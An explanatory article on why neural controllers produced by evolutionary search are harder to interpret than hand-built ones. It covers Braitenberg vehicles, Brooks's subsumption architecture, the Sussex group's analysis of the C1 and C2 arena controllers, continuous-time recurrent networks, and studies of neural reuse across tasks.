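# Why neural controllers shaped by evolution are harder to read than hand-built ones

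## Hand-built and evolved controllers: the background

A controller is the network or program that turns the sensor readings of an agent, either a physical or a simulated robot, into motor commands. Engineers usually build controllers by hand, choosing each part and connection for a stated purpose. Since the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics have also produced them by a kind of artificial breeding. A computer generates many candidate networks, tests how each one makes the agent behave, and makes the next batch by recombining and altering the better ones. Even when an evolved controller works well, the people who ran the search may not understand how it works, because nobody decided what any of its neurons was for.

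Reading a controller means being able to say what each part does, predict what happens when a part changes, and predict what the agent will do in untested conditions. A full wiring diagram isn't enough for this. A common way to check a reading is a knockout, in which researchers remove or silence one part and measure how far performance falls.

### Two controllers that people can read

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described fourteen imaginary vehicles in a 1984 book and, as the textbook chapter *Braitenberg Vehicles* recounts, used words such as fear, aggression and love for what they did. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front, two wheels with a motor each, and two wires. The wires cross, so that the right sensor drives the left motor and the left sensor drives the right motor. More light means a faster wheel. Write $s_L$ and $s_R$ for the two light readings,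 $k$ for the strength of each wire and $d$ for the distance between the wheels. The wheel speeds and the rate of turning to the right are then

$$v_L = k\,s_R, \qquad v_R = k\,s_L, \qquad \text{turn rate} = \frac{v_L - v_R}{d} = \frac{k\,(s_R - s_L)}{d}.$$

A lamp on the right makes $s_R$ the larger reading, so the left wheel runs faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. Make's *Arduino-powered Braitenberg vehicle* describes a light-seeking robot with the same crossed wiring.

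The vehicle's behavior, including how it changes when the wiring is altered, follows from that line of algebra. In the dark, the vehicle stands still. If the wire from the right sensor is cut, the left wheel stops, and the vehicle pivots to the left for as long as its left sensor detects light. Uncrossing the wires flips the sign, so the vehicle turns away from lamps. With the wires crossed, a vehicle placed between two equal lamps should head for the gap until a slight drift brings it closer to one lamp, and then turn toward that lamp.

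A two-wire controller would be easy to read however it was made, so a larger one makes a fairer example. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, described one built at MIT. Robot builders at the time mostly arranged a controller as a chain, from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and the robot could not run until every link existed. Brooks divided the problem by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it explore. The planned levels continued up to level 7, which would reason about how objects behave. The 1986 robot had levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

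Each layer consists of small, named modules that pass messages along wires. In level 0, Sonar turns the readings of twelve range sensors into a map of nearby obstacles. Feelforce treats every obstacle as a repelling force and adds the forces up. Runaway orders a turn when the total grows large, and Collide halts the robot if something lies dead ahead. Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which bends that heading away from obstacles. Avoid's command replaces Runaway's on its way to the motors. This replacement gives the design its name, subsumption architecture. A higher layer takes over the role of a lower one by overriding its signals, while the lower layer keeps running unchanged.

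With level 0 alone, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something moved towards it, and two people could herd it through doorways. The named parts also make failures easy to trace. Sometimes a sonar error set a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove towards it until the wall's repulsion nearly cancelled the pull of the goal, then stopped because the remaining force was too small for Avoid to act on. Whenlook, a level 2 module that detects idleness, then started a search for a new goal. With level 1 running, the robot also tended to overshoot into spots that triggered Runaway, which Brooks attributed to uncalibrated sonars and repulsion functions.

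### The early case for evolving controllers

A group at the University of Sussex worried about interactions between parts. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, call the older sense-plan-act designs fragile and computationally demanding. They expect Brooks's approach to run into trouble too, because the designer still has to foresee how the layers will affect one another, both inside the robot and through its environment. Ten modules form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, describe the growth in the number of interactions as exponential, which is right if any combination of modules can matter but too strong if only pairs do.

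Evolving a controller requires the experimenter to specify less than building one by hand. The experimenter needs a fitness function, which scores behaviour so that the search can choose which candidates reproduce. Husbands and colleagues observe that the field assumes judging how well a robot did a task is generally easier than specifying how it should do it. The experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance whether the controller will be divided by function, by behaviour or in some other way. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) accept that evolution could well produce modules or a hierarchy, but think these need not follow "human designers' prejudices".

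The same reasoning led the group to evolve networks of simple units. Brooks had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language, but Cliff and colleagues object that each high-level command already reflects its author's idea of how to divide the task. They also expect mutating such commands to change fitness more abruptly, which makes the search harder. Networks with feedback loops and time delays looked more promising, and they have so many adjustable parameters that Husbands and colleagues thought only automated search could explore them properly. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano credits Cliff, Harvey and Husbands with naming the new field.

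The 1992 paper combines an argument about complexity with simulated robots that evolved over generations to roam an office-like space. It doesn't compare a hand-designed controller with an evolved one on the same task, so it gives decent evidence that evolution can work but rather little that hand design would have failed.

Critics also assumed that evolved systems would be impossible to understand. Husbands and colleagues reply that nothing suggests the systems will be impenetrable, and that even if they were, a robust and reliable robot would still mean that an important part of the research had succeeded. The first reply is a prediction that analysis will work, which the group tested by dissecting several of its networks, including two that it labelled C1 and C2. The second, by contrast, would let behavioural testing substitute for understanding.

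### The evolutionary loop

The Sussex group's gantry robot is an example of the procedure. It carried a camera and hung from an overhead frame, and its first task was to approach a wall covered in white paper. Husbands and colleagues ran the loop as follows.

1. Each candidate starts as a genotype, a string of characters. The string lists the network's units in order. After a marker come the unit's own properties and then its outgoing links, each with a type and an instruction for finding its target, such as "jump three units forward". A second, shorter string fixes which patches of the camera image the robot can see.
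2. A program decodes the string into a working network. Since the links are jumps and not fixed addresses, the offspring of two legal strings is always legal too.
3. The network drives the robot in four trials of about 25 seconds, each from the same far corner but facing a different way. At 20 moments in each trial the computer records $Y_i$, the robot's distance from the wall opposite the paper, and adds the values up: $\sum_{i=1}^{20} Y_i$. The worst of the four totals becomes the candidate's fitness.
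4. The computer ranks the 30 candidates and picks parents, giving the best one twice the chance of the median one. The best also passes unchanged into the next generation.
5. Crossover splices the strings of two parents together, and mutation flips a few characters at random, on average 1.8 bits in each network string. The new strings go back to step 2.

One generation took about an hour and a half. In two runs, it took fewer than ten generations to evolve robots that turned away from the side walls by vision alone and then drove straight to the white wall. To help the search, the experimenters had started it from clones of one random individual they had picked because its behaviour looked vaguely interesting.

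The sum in step 3 contains only distances, so a tidy network and a tangled one that take the robot along the same path get the same score. Harvey and colleagues compared one of their evolved networks to a bowl of spaghetti and blamed this partly on the lack of any penalty for unnecessary links. They expected that penalizing each link would give more concise networks. Even without a penalty, though, the search tended towards small networks, because the first generation had at most one internal unit per network and the breeding method let the strings grow only gradually.

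Selection can also favour controllers that exploit noise, which an engineer would more likely treat as a nuisance. *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993) examines a simulated robot that scored higher the more time it spent near the centre of a round arena. The units in its networks add a little random noise to their inputs. In one controller, this noise made the signal to the right motor wander between about 0.55 and 0.79, crossing the border between half speed and full speed at 0.67. The wheel therefore kept switching between the two speeds, which mixed straight stretches into the robot's circling and raised its score. This use of noise isn't apparent from a list of connections, so one has to watch the signals over time to find it.

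### The continuous-time recurrent neural network

The Sussex units were a homemade type with separate channels for excitation and for a "veto" that shuts another unit off. Much of the other work on evolved controllers uses the continuous-time recurrent neural network. "Recurrent" means that signals can travel in loops, so a neuron's activity can come back to influence it later. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, evolved one with fourteen neurons to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Leaving out a scaling factor that Beer applied to the sensory neurons, each neuron $i$ in a network of $N$ neurons obeys

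$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the neuron's internal state and $dy_i/dt$ is its rate of change. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The term $-y_i$ is a leak that makes the state decay to zero when nothing else influences it. The weight $w_{ji}$ gives the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The bias $\theta_j$ shifts the level at which neuron $j$ becomes active, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to an output between 0 and 1. $I_i$ is outside input, such as a sensor reading. Evolution sets the weights, biases and time constants. A fully connected network of $N$ neurons has $N^2 + 2N$ of these parameters, or 120 for ten neurons.

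A single neuron with a connection to itself shows why such networks are hard to read as a simple mapping from input to output. It comes to rest where $y = w\,\sigma(y+\theta) + I$. With $w = 8$, $\theta = -4$ and no input, it has two stable resting states, at $y \approx 0.17$ and $y \approx 7.83$, with outputs of about 0.02 and 0.98. A brief strong input pushes the neuron from the low state to the high one, and it stays there after the input has gone, so the output can't be predicted from the present input alone. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) gives the general condition for such resting states to appear or vanish in networks of any size. For one neuron, the condition reduces to $w\,\sigma' = 1$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. That slope never exceeds ¼, so a lone neuron needs a self-connection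 stronger than 4 to hold two states.

The 2021 paper calls these networks arguably the simplest continuous-time model with the nonlinear dynamics and feedback of nervous systems. With enough neurons they can approximate any dynamics, so the equation does little to limit what evolution might find. They are still in use. *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses a variant to control how its simulated agents move.

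### Overlap, degeneracy and redundancy

Functional overlap means that one part of a network contributes to two or more functions. Each wire in the Braitenberg vehicle serves one wheel, but in a controller from about the twentieth generation of the round-arena experiment, Husbands and colleagues found that unit 12 drove both wheels. It kept the right motor at full speed and, through a link that halved its signal, the left motor at half speed, so the robot circled. Removing unit 12 takes away the drive to both wheels, so "the unit for the right wheel" would be a wrong label even though the right wheel does stop.

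Degeneracy, which does not imply decay here, means that structurally different parts or circuits produce the same function. Unit 12 could stay active without sensor input because it was a "generator unit", as the 1993 paper calls it. Its feedback loops returned enough of its output for random noise to build up until the signal reached its maximum. A unit with three loops to itself has a probability above 0.999 of reaching that maximum within 40 update cycles. The same mathematics applies to two units that excite each other, so a self-exciting unit and a mutually exciting pair are different circuits that perform the same function.

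If both circuits sit in the same network and feed the same motor, that is degeneracy within a network. It can mislead a knockout test, because the robot may drive on as before when either circuit is silenced, making both look idle. Redundancy can mislead the test in the same way, but its parts are identical copies. The difference matters because different circuits may not share the weaknesses that identical copies do. A veto on either unit of the mutually exciting pair breaks the loop, whereas the self-exciting unit can be shut off in only one place. Authors don't always distinguish the two terms. Brooks cites pigeons, which have more than four independent ways of finding their direction, as a case of "redundant" sensors, but they are degenerate by the definitions used here.

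Degeneracy across networks differs from degeneracy within one, since each network may contain only one circuit for the job. By about generation 70 of the arena experiment, the fittest controller no longer used unit 12 as its generator. Unit 8 had essentially taken over that role, through two feedback loops with unit 12 and one with unit 10. A knockout can give a clear result in either the earlier or the later controller, but the result from one doesn't apply to the other.

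## Reading two evolved robot controllers step by step

C1 and C2 are two of the evolved networks that the Sussex group analysed. Each steers a simulated robot to the centre of a round arena and keeps it there. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) worked out how each network does this, because they wanted to stop treating evolved networks as "magical black boxes". They borrowed their methods from neuroethology, the study of how animals' nervous systems produce behaviour. The two robots behave almost alike, although their networks have little in common.

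### The task and the parts

The robot is a cylinder with two driven wheels, a bumper at each end, four whiskers and two eyes. Each eye measures only the overall brightness of its field of view. The arena has a black wall, a white floor and a white ceiling, and is otherwise empty. Evolution chose the network's links, the number of internal units, the width of the eyes' field of view and the eyes' angle from the robot's centre line.

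Each test lasted 100 time steps and usually began near the wall, with the robot facing a random way. The score was

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{100} \exp\left(-s\,|r(t)|^2\right),$$

where $r(t)$ is the robot's position relative to the centre at step $t$, and the scale factor $s$ makes positions near the wall worth almost nothing. A robot that sat at the exact centre throughout would score 100. Since the journey there takes time, Cliff and colleagues put the practical maximum at 75 to 85. Nothing in the formula refers to light.

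The group started eight separate populations of 60 random candidates and ran each for 100 generations. Every candidate took eight tests and was judged by its lowest score, because the best or average score can be deceptively high. Each population therefore needed 48,000 tests, which took one workstation of the time about a day. In a typical batch, three to five of the eight populations improved only moderately on their random ancestors. C1 and C2 were the fittest individuals from the two best populations, so they represent the method at its most successful. *Incremental Evolution of Neural Network Architectures for Adaptive Behaviour* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, 1992) reports that both averaged around 65, with peaks near 80.

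All units follow the same rule. A unit adds up its excitatory inputs to get $x$, adds a random number $n$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and sends out $F(x+n)$, where

$$F(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ z/2 & 0 < z < 2 \\ 1 & z \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

A single signal therefore loses half its strength at each unit it passes through. If $x$ exceeds 0.75, the unit also sends a veto along any veto links it has, which cuts the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero. Every link has a weight of 1 and the same short delay.

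Each wheel takes its signal from a pair of output units. In C1, the left wheel receives the output of unit 11 minus that of unit 12, and the right wheel receives the output of unit 13 minus that of unit 14. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, and the motor rounds it to one of five speeds: full or half forward, off, and half or full reverse.

### Reducing C1

C1 has fifteen units: eight sensor inputs, three internal units and four outputs. Its full wiring diagram doesn't make clear how it works, so Cliff and colleagues simplified it in steps.

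1. They deleted units without outputs. Unit 0, the front bumper's input unit, sends no signal to any other unit, so neither it nor the links into it can affect the wheels. The group suspected that many such parts were "evolutionary scaffolding", left over from earlier generations in which they did something useful.
2. They recorded the activity of every unit during a run and deleted those that stayed inactive while the robot steered by sight. This removed circuits that matter only in a collision. Eleven units remained.
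3. They switched off the noise inside the units and ran the robot again. With noise, they had found it hard to see which units rose and fell together. Without it, the approach to the centre split into a tight turn and then a wider turn the other way, followed by a spin on the spot.
4. They redrew the diagram, ignoring the original division into input, internal and output units where it no longer fitted.

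The third step is possible only in an artificial network, since nobody can switch off the noise in an animal's neurons. The second step is riskier than it looks, because a unit that stays quiet in one run may matter in another. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution*, recommend testing the robot again after each deletion to make sure its performance hasn't changed.

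### Touch units that became switches

Three of the eleven remaining units started out as inputs for touch sensors: unit 1 for the back bumper, unit 2 for the front right whisker and unit 4 for the back left whisker. They stay in the diagram even though C1 turns away from the wall by sight before any whisker reaches it. The touch sensors were useful in early generations. Once vision replaced them, the touch units had little use, and mutations could connect them to the eyes with little loss of performance. Cliff and colleagues describe this kind of reallocation as not uncommon in their networks.

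Unit 2 became the most important switch in C1. When the view is bright, unit 6, one of the two eye units, excites unit 2, which vetoes unit 12. When the view darkens, unit 2 stops vetoing unit 12, which then becomes active. Unit 12 opposes the left wheel's forward signal and excites units 13 and 14, which control the right wheel. Anyone relying on the original labels would have taken unit 2 for a collision detector. The whisker is still attached to it, so a bump to the whisker should affect unit 2 much as bright light does.

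To follow the switch through a run, we need to know what the robot sees. The view is brightest when the robot stands at the wall and faces the centre, because the far wall is only a thin dark strip between the white floor and ceiling. It's darker when the robot faces a nearby wall or stands at the centre, where the wall fills more of the view. The outputs of the four motor units in each phase, taken from the group's diagrams, give the following wheel speeds.

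| Phase | Unit 11 | Unit 12 | Unit 13 | Unit 14 | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | half forward | off | tight right turn |
| Transition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | off | half forward | tight left turn |
| Second approach | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | half forward | full forward | wide left turn |
| Spin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | half reverse | half forward | spin to the left |

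At the start, all units are at zero and the view is fairly bright, so unit 2 keeps unit 12 off. The light signal reaches unit 11 through the network and drives the left wheel, turning the robot right until it faces the dark wall. As the brightness falls, unit 2 stops inhibiting unit 12, which briefly excites units 13 and 14. The robot swings left, away from the wall, and the view brightens. Unit 2 then shuts unit 12 off again, and unit 14 turns off too, but unit 13 stays on because it excites itself. This keeps the right wheel at full speed, and the robot follows a wide curve towards the centre. There the view darkens, unit 12 becomes active again, and the robot spins.

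Unit 2 responds in the same way to a nearby wall and to the middle of the arena, so it isn't a detector for the centre. Cliff and colleagues note that the transition can count as a very brief spin. The two cases differ because of what the robot sees next. Close to the wall, a small turn brings the light back and ends the spin, whereas at the centre the view stays dark in every direction and the spin continues.

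The robot also drifts sideways a little as it spins, because interactions among units 1, 8, 10 and 11 sometimes make unit 11 cut out for a moment. Brightness is practically constant over a fairly large zone around the centre, so a robot that spun on one spot could stay just inside the edge of that zone and score lower. Drifting gives it a better chance of crossing the exact centre. If it drifts out of the zone, the light returns and the robot goes back to the second approach.

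### C2 does the job with one eye

C2 also moves its robot smoothly to the centre and keeps it there, but the robot travels in reverse and ends by driving in small circles instead of spinning. Its eyes have the same 45-degree field of view as C1's but sit 60 degrees either side of the centre line instead of 6. They therefore face out to the sides and their views don't overlap, whereas C1's overlap a lot.

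The same procedure reduced C2's sixteen units to a smaller visual circuit. Unit 6, which takes the left eye's signal, could then be left out too, because it has only veto links and its input never got high enough to trigger a veto in the recorded runs. C2 was therefore steering with only its right eye in those runs.

The remaining diagram was hard to follow, so Cliff and colleagues looked for units that merely pass a signal on. Unit 9, for example, takes input only from unit 11 and sends it onward at half strength after an extra delay, so it amounts to a link with a weight of 0.5. Two parallel links from unit 10 to unit 1 amount to one link with a weight of 2. The experimenters had fixed all weights at 1, but evolution had in effect produced other weights from spare units and duplicate links. Once the group redrew these as single weighted links, the diagram had fewer parts and the important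 part was easier to find.

That part is unit 1, which also began as a touch unit. If the right eye receives enough light, unit 1 vetoes unit 15, one of the motor units, and the robot starts a tight turn. Away from the centre, the turn soon points the eye at something darker, so the veto ends and the robot drives straight. The robot reaches the centre by driving in a straight line, interrupted by short turns. In the central zone, the brightness hardly changes as the robot turns, so it can keep turning.

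Light therefore has opposite effects in the two controllers. In C1 a bright view prevents the spin that keeps the robot at the centre, and in C2 it keeps the final turn going. Someone who had just understood C1 might look in C2 for a unit through which light suppresses the final manoeuvre, but C2 has none. Both populations started from random networks of the same kind and evolved under the same score.

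### How noise becomes a steady signal

Switching off the noise made C1 readable, but the controllers used that noise. Cliff and colleagues wrote that performance didn't fall significantly without it. In their other report of the same month, they tested C1 and C2 80 times at each of several noise levels and found that both performed much worse with zero noise. Peak scores stayed high, but more runs scored near zero, because activity in the network could die down until the robot stopped moving. The two reports probably differ because the noise-free account came from runs in which the robot reached the centre. As noise increased, C1 got worse gradually and could still approach the centre at ±0.8, whereas C2 soon failed.

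The companion paper by Husbands and colleagues explains why these networks need noise. Suppose a unit's only input is its own output, which returns through $m$ separate links. Between the limits of 0 and 1, the rule for a single unit gives

$$O_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m\,O_t + n_t\right).$$

For three loops this is $1.5\,O_t + 0.5\,n_t$. Although the noise averages zero, the output climbs because it can't go below zero. Negative noise leaves a silent unit silent, while positive noise produces a small output that the loops multiply by 1.5 in the next cycle. Once the output has passed 0.1, even the most negative noise can't lower it, since $1.5 \times 0.1 - 0.05 = 0.1$. If the noise roughly cancels out from there, the output grows by half each cycle and reaches its maximum in about six cycles.

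The output then stays at the maximum, because three full-strength signals minus the worst noise total 2.9, and full output requires only 2. With two loops, the total is 1.9, so the output falls to 0.95 and then fluctuates. Without any noise, a silent unit stays silent no matter how many loops it has.

Husbands and colleagues get the same answer from a slightly different equation, $O_t = k(O_{t-1} + n_t)$, where $k$ is half the number of loops. For the output to stay at 1 despite the worst noise, $k(1 - 0.1)$ must exceed 1, so $k$ must be greater than 1.11. Three loops give $k = 1.5$, which is enough, and two give $k = 1.0$, which isn't. Their equation multiplies the noise along with the signal, although the unit as they define it adds the noise only once. The result is the same either way. Since the network runs for at least 40 cycles each time the robot moves, the build-up is normally over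 within one movement step.

Nearly all the successful networks studied had at least one unit with three or more such loops. In C1, unit 13 also excites itself, but less reliably. When the noise is present, the unit can switch on or off by itself, so the robot may change between the two approach phases several times on its way to the centre.

### A motor signal balanced on a threshold

The companion paper also analyzes the noisy motor signal that widened a robot's circles in the round-arena experiment. That robot had only touch sensors and came from a population of 100, so its network is neither C1 nor C2, though its units are the same.

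The signal for the right wheel comes from that network's unit 12. It receives 1.0 from unit 8, which acts as the generator, about 0.25 from unit 5 and about 0.1 from unit 6. Passing through unit 12 halves the total:

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.25 + 0.1}{2} = 0.675.$$

That is almost exactly the boundary between half speed and full speed. Unit 12's own noise, once halved, can move the signal by at most 0.05 in either direction, and the rest of the variation comes from noise in its inputs. Unit 8 also holds the left wheel at half speed, so the robot drives straight when the signal is below the boundary and curves when it is above.

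According to this arithmetic, the average signal would be 0.55 without unit 5's contribution, so the wheel would stay at half speed and the robot would drive straight until it hit something. Yet unit 5 supplies less than a fifth of unit 12's input, and on the wiring diagram it looks like any other whisker unit. Husbands and colleagues call the tuned oscillator a remarkable result and think it would have been difficult to design by hand.

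### Explained, but without a clear structure

Cliff and colleagues reported "no clearly identifiable structure" in almost all the networks they had analysed, and gave C2 as a clear example. They were a little more hopeful about C1, where the way unit 2 suppresses units 12 and 14 vaguely reminded them of subsumption, with the approach behaviour overriding the spin. They thought it was too early for strong claims, but at the end of the report they insisted that analysis had shown them what happens inside the networks.

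These two statements are compatible because the explanation of C1 is a sequence of events rather than a list of parts and their jobs. No unit has the task of finding the centre. The robot gets there because a turn changes what it sees, which changes which units are active, which changes the turn. By contrast, a reader can learn a good deal about Brooks's robot from its module names before it has moved. The group needed recordings of a running robot to explain C1, and the diagram would have been of little use without them.

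The experimenters also worked under unusually good conditions, with networks of about fifteen units, links of equal weight, and the ability to record everything. They left out the circuits for handling collisions, so they explained only one of the controller's behaviours. Their account of C1 fits the behaviour they saw without noise, but they don't report silencing unit 2 to check whether the robot then failed as the account predicts. The account is therefore well supported for the recorded runs but less so for a damaged C1.

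The approach also worked on a physical robot. Husbands and colleagues evolved a controller for the gantry robot that drove towards a white paper triangle and ignored a rectangle of the same width and height. They again cut the network down to its active part, which used only two of the three available patches of the camera image. The robot rotated when both patches were equally bright and drove straight ahead when they differed, so it locked on to the triangle's sloping edge and followed it to the target.

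Tracing C2's circuit explained why the robot starts and stops each turn, but explaining why the turns bring it to the centre took a map of its likely movements. The group had first concluded that both controllers recognised the centre by a particular level of brightness. Cliff and colleagues later called that conclusion mistaken, after C2 kept working in arenas with walls of other heights. To find out why it did, they described the robot's situation by two numbers for each eye: its distance from the centre and the angle at which it pointed relative to the centre. They used the network's main feedback loops to calculate which way the robot would most likely move from each combination. At every wall height, the predicted movements led to at least one attractor, a state in which the robot settles, where its behaviour was close to the best possible. The simulated robot's paths agreed closely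 with the prediction.

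## Functional overlap: the same neurons serve several behaviours

C1 and C2 each had a single task, but evolution still repurposed existing parts, for example by turning touch units into switches. Later researchers evolved networks to perform two or more tasks and examined how much of the network the tasks shared. In one agent with only two internal neurons, both tasks depended on both neurons.

### Why selection tends to reuse parts

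Evolutionary search builds each generation from networks that already do something useful. If a few neurons turn the agent towards an object, adjusting their weights may be enough to produce a second behaviour. A separate circuit would need several new links, and the early ones might bring no gain by themselves, so reuse is often easier to find. Small networks also have few neurons to spare.

The fitness function usually does nothing to prevent behaviours from sharing neurons. An engineer might keep the neurons for two behaviours separate to test or repair one behaviour without disturbing the other, but a score based on behaviour doesn't reward that separation.

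*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) reviews theories in which new abilities build on existing brain circuits, which often keep their old uses. Across 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language and memory, a typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from nine domains. Anderson suggests that a local circuit has a fixed low-level function, or "working", that many tasks can use for different purposes. More recently, The Debrief reported that one group of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice could switch between holding sensory information and holding a plan of action.

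Part of Anderson's case that brain circuits have fixed workings doesn't apply to simulated controllers. Anderson argues that if circuits could easily take on any job, each function would stay in one place to avoid long connections, but newer functions such as language are widely scattered. In most simulated networks, long connections carry no penalty and mutation can change any weight, so a circuit's working may be much less stable.

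Setzler and Izquierdo (2017), in *Adaptability and Neural Reuse in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, followed neural reuse over 2,500 generations. Their simulated agent moves sideways along the floor while an object falls from above, which it senses with seven rays that fan out from its body. In task A, the agent should catch circles and avoid horizontal lines. Task B is the reverse. The network has five interneurons, which are the neurons between the sensory and motor neurons. Each population evolved for task A until its best member scored 95%, then for task B until its best member reached the same score, and kept alternating between the two.

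An agent's scores on the two tasks add up to 100%, because distance from the object lowers one score by as much as it raises the other. No single network could therefore do both tasks, and the only possible sign of reuse was how little the weights had to change after each switch. In the run that Setzler and Izquierdo describe in most detail, the population needed around 500 generations to reach the threshold for each task the first time, and between 1 and 30 after that. By then, the best networks for the opposite tasks had nearly identical wiring and used the same strategy, in which the agent swept back and forth beneath the object several times before centring itself or moving away.

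To find out what had changed, Setzler and Izquierdo made many slightly altered copies of two networks that were equally good at task A. One came from before the population had evolved on task B, and most of its copies still scored well on A. The other came from the population's second period on A, and its copies' scores varied much more. The population had moved to a region where small changes in the weights produce large changes in behaviour, including the opposite behaviour, although the score did not directly reward this sensitivity.

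However, 17 of 40 runs never reached the threshold, and only 9 of the other 23 adapted faster as the switching went on. The two tasks are also closely related, so the experiment provides little evidence about reuse between less similar tasks.

An evolutionary search sometimes fails to produce one network that can perform two behaviours. In *The Role of Modularity and Neuro-Regulation for the Production of Multiple Behaviors* (2020), robots without a regulatory mechanism in their networks couldn't learn both required behaviours. This was probably because one behaviour developed first, after which robots tested on it scored well and those tested on the other scored badly, largely regardless of ability. Adding up each robot's scores from two episodes helped.

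### Falling objects and a balanced pole

In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2018) evolved agents for two tasks that need different skills. The agent again has a round body that moves sideways, and it senses objects with seven rays, here spread over 30 degrees. Each ray feeds a sensory neuron, and every sensory neuron connects to every interneuron. The interneurons form a continuous-time recurrent network and drive two motor neurons, one for each direction. The difference between the motor outputs sets the agent's acceleration.

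In the falling-object task, the agent has to catch circles and avoid lines. Let $d$ be the sideways distance between agent and object when the object reaches the agent's level, scaled so that 45 units or more counts as 1. A circle trial scores $1-|d|$ and a line trial scores $|d|$. The final score is the average over eight starting positions for each shape.

In the pole-balancing task, a pole stands on the agent's centre, and the agent has to move to keep it upright. The score is the average of $\cos(6\theta)$ over 500 seconds, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from the vertical. The cosine is 1 when the pole is upright and 0 at 15 degrees, the edge of the agent's view. The agent sees the pole through the same seven rays, but each ray detects it only within one degree on either side. Because the rays are about five degrees apart, the pole is out of sight for much of its swing.

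Candadai and Izquierdo ran 100 independent searches for each condition. Agents with a single task evolved for 1,000 generations, and agents with two tasks evolved for 2,000. The two-task searches followed three schedules: both tasks from the start, 500 generations of pole-balancing before adding the falling objects, or 1,000 generations of falling objects before adding the pole. All three gave similar results.

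For agents with two tasks, fitness was the product of the two scores, which makes it hard for an agent that is good at only one task to achieve high fitness. An agent that scores 98% on one task and 50% on the other has a fitness of 49%, whereas averaging the scores would give it 74%.

The smallest networks that could do either task alone had two interneurons. The best scores were 98.5% on the falling-object task and 98.44% on pole balancing. Candadai and Izquierdo then tested each group on the other group's task and found that learning one task gave little or no benefit on the other. The pole-balancers did no better than random networks on the falling-object task, and the object-catchers did only slightly better than random networks at balancing the pole.

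Two interneurons were still enough for one agent to perform both tasks. The best such agent, from the schedule that began with pole-balancing, scored 95.8% with the falling objects and 95.4% with the pole, about three points below the best specialists. It receives no input indicating which task it faces. Its weights stay fixed during each trial, and it has no neuromodulation (signals that change how neurons respond without changing the connections between them). The whole agent has 32 evolved parameters, by Candadai and Izquierdo's formula.

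### Shared wiring, attractors and transients

Candadai and Izquierdo compare behaviours at three levels: the wiring they use, the attractors the network settles into, and the transients, which are the paths its activity takes before it settles. Two behaviours can share wiring without sharing attractors, or share both without sharing transients.

Neither task could be done with one interneuron, so an agent that does both tasks with two interneurons must use both interneurons for each task. The evidence for this is that searches failed to find a one-interneuron solution, which doesn't prove that none exists. But it's fairly convincing, because there were so few parameters to search and each network size was run 100 times.

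To find the network's attractors, Candadai and Izquierdo froze the agent's situation, for example with a circle at a fixed position relative to the body, so that the network's input stayed constant. They then started the network from different states and recorded where it settled. They repeated this for many situations from circle-catching, line-avoiding and pole-balancing.

For each input, the network had exactly one resting state. Unlike the self-exciting neuron, which can stay in a high or a low state under the same input, it had no separate "circle mode" and "pole mode" to switch between. Its resting state moved as the input changed. Some positions occurred in more than one behaviour, but each behaviour also had positions of its own, so the behaviours' resting states overlapped only partly.

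In a real trial, the object or pole keeps moving, so the input changes, and the network's resting state moves with it, before the network can settle. Candadai and Izquierdo compared the paths the network actually takes, called transients, and found that they differed between circle-catching and pole-balancing for part of the time. In one phase, though, the interneurons' inputs and outputs and the motor outputs all matched almost exactly once the recordings were shifted in time.

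### How the same activity can accompany different behaviours

In the matching phase, the agent does two different things. During a circle trial, it keeps the circle on ray 1, at the edge of its view. During a pole trial, it keeps the pole swinging around the middle rays. The two situations can produce the same activity because interneuron $i$ receives only a weighted sum of the sensory outputs,

$$S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_{ki}\,o_k,$$

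where $o_k$ is the output of the sensory neuron for ray $k$ and $w_{ki}$ is the weight of its link to the interneuron. Ray 1 and the middle rays have different weights, but their contributions can still add up to the same total. An interneuron with the same total and the same state behaves in the same way, whichever ray the signal came from.

The motor commands are then the same too, and the agent makes the same side-to-side movements. In one trial these movements keep a circle at the edge of its view, and in the other they keep a pole nearly upright. Candadai and Izquierdo trace the difference to the earlier part of each trial, when the network's activity is still specific to the task. During that part, a circle that starts in the middle moves to the edge ray, while the pole ends up in the centre. After that, the agent can do either task by keeping the object on a single ray.

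The positions follow from the objects' shapes and the scoring. A circle in the middle of the view would cross several rays at once, so the agent can track it with one ray only at the edge. The pole never crosses more than one ray at once, and the score is highest when it is upright. In Anderson's terms, tracking an object on one ray is a single "working" with two "uses".

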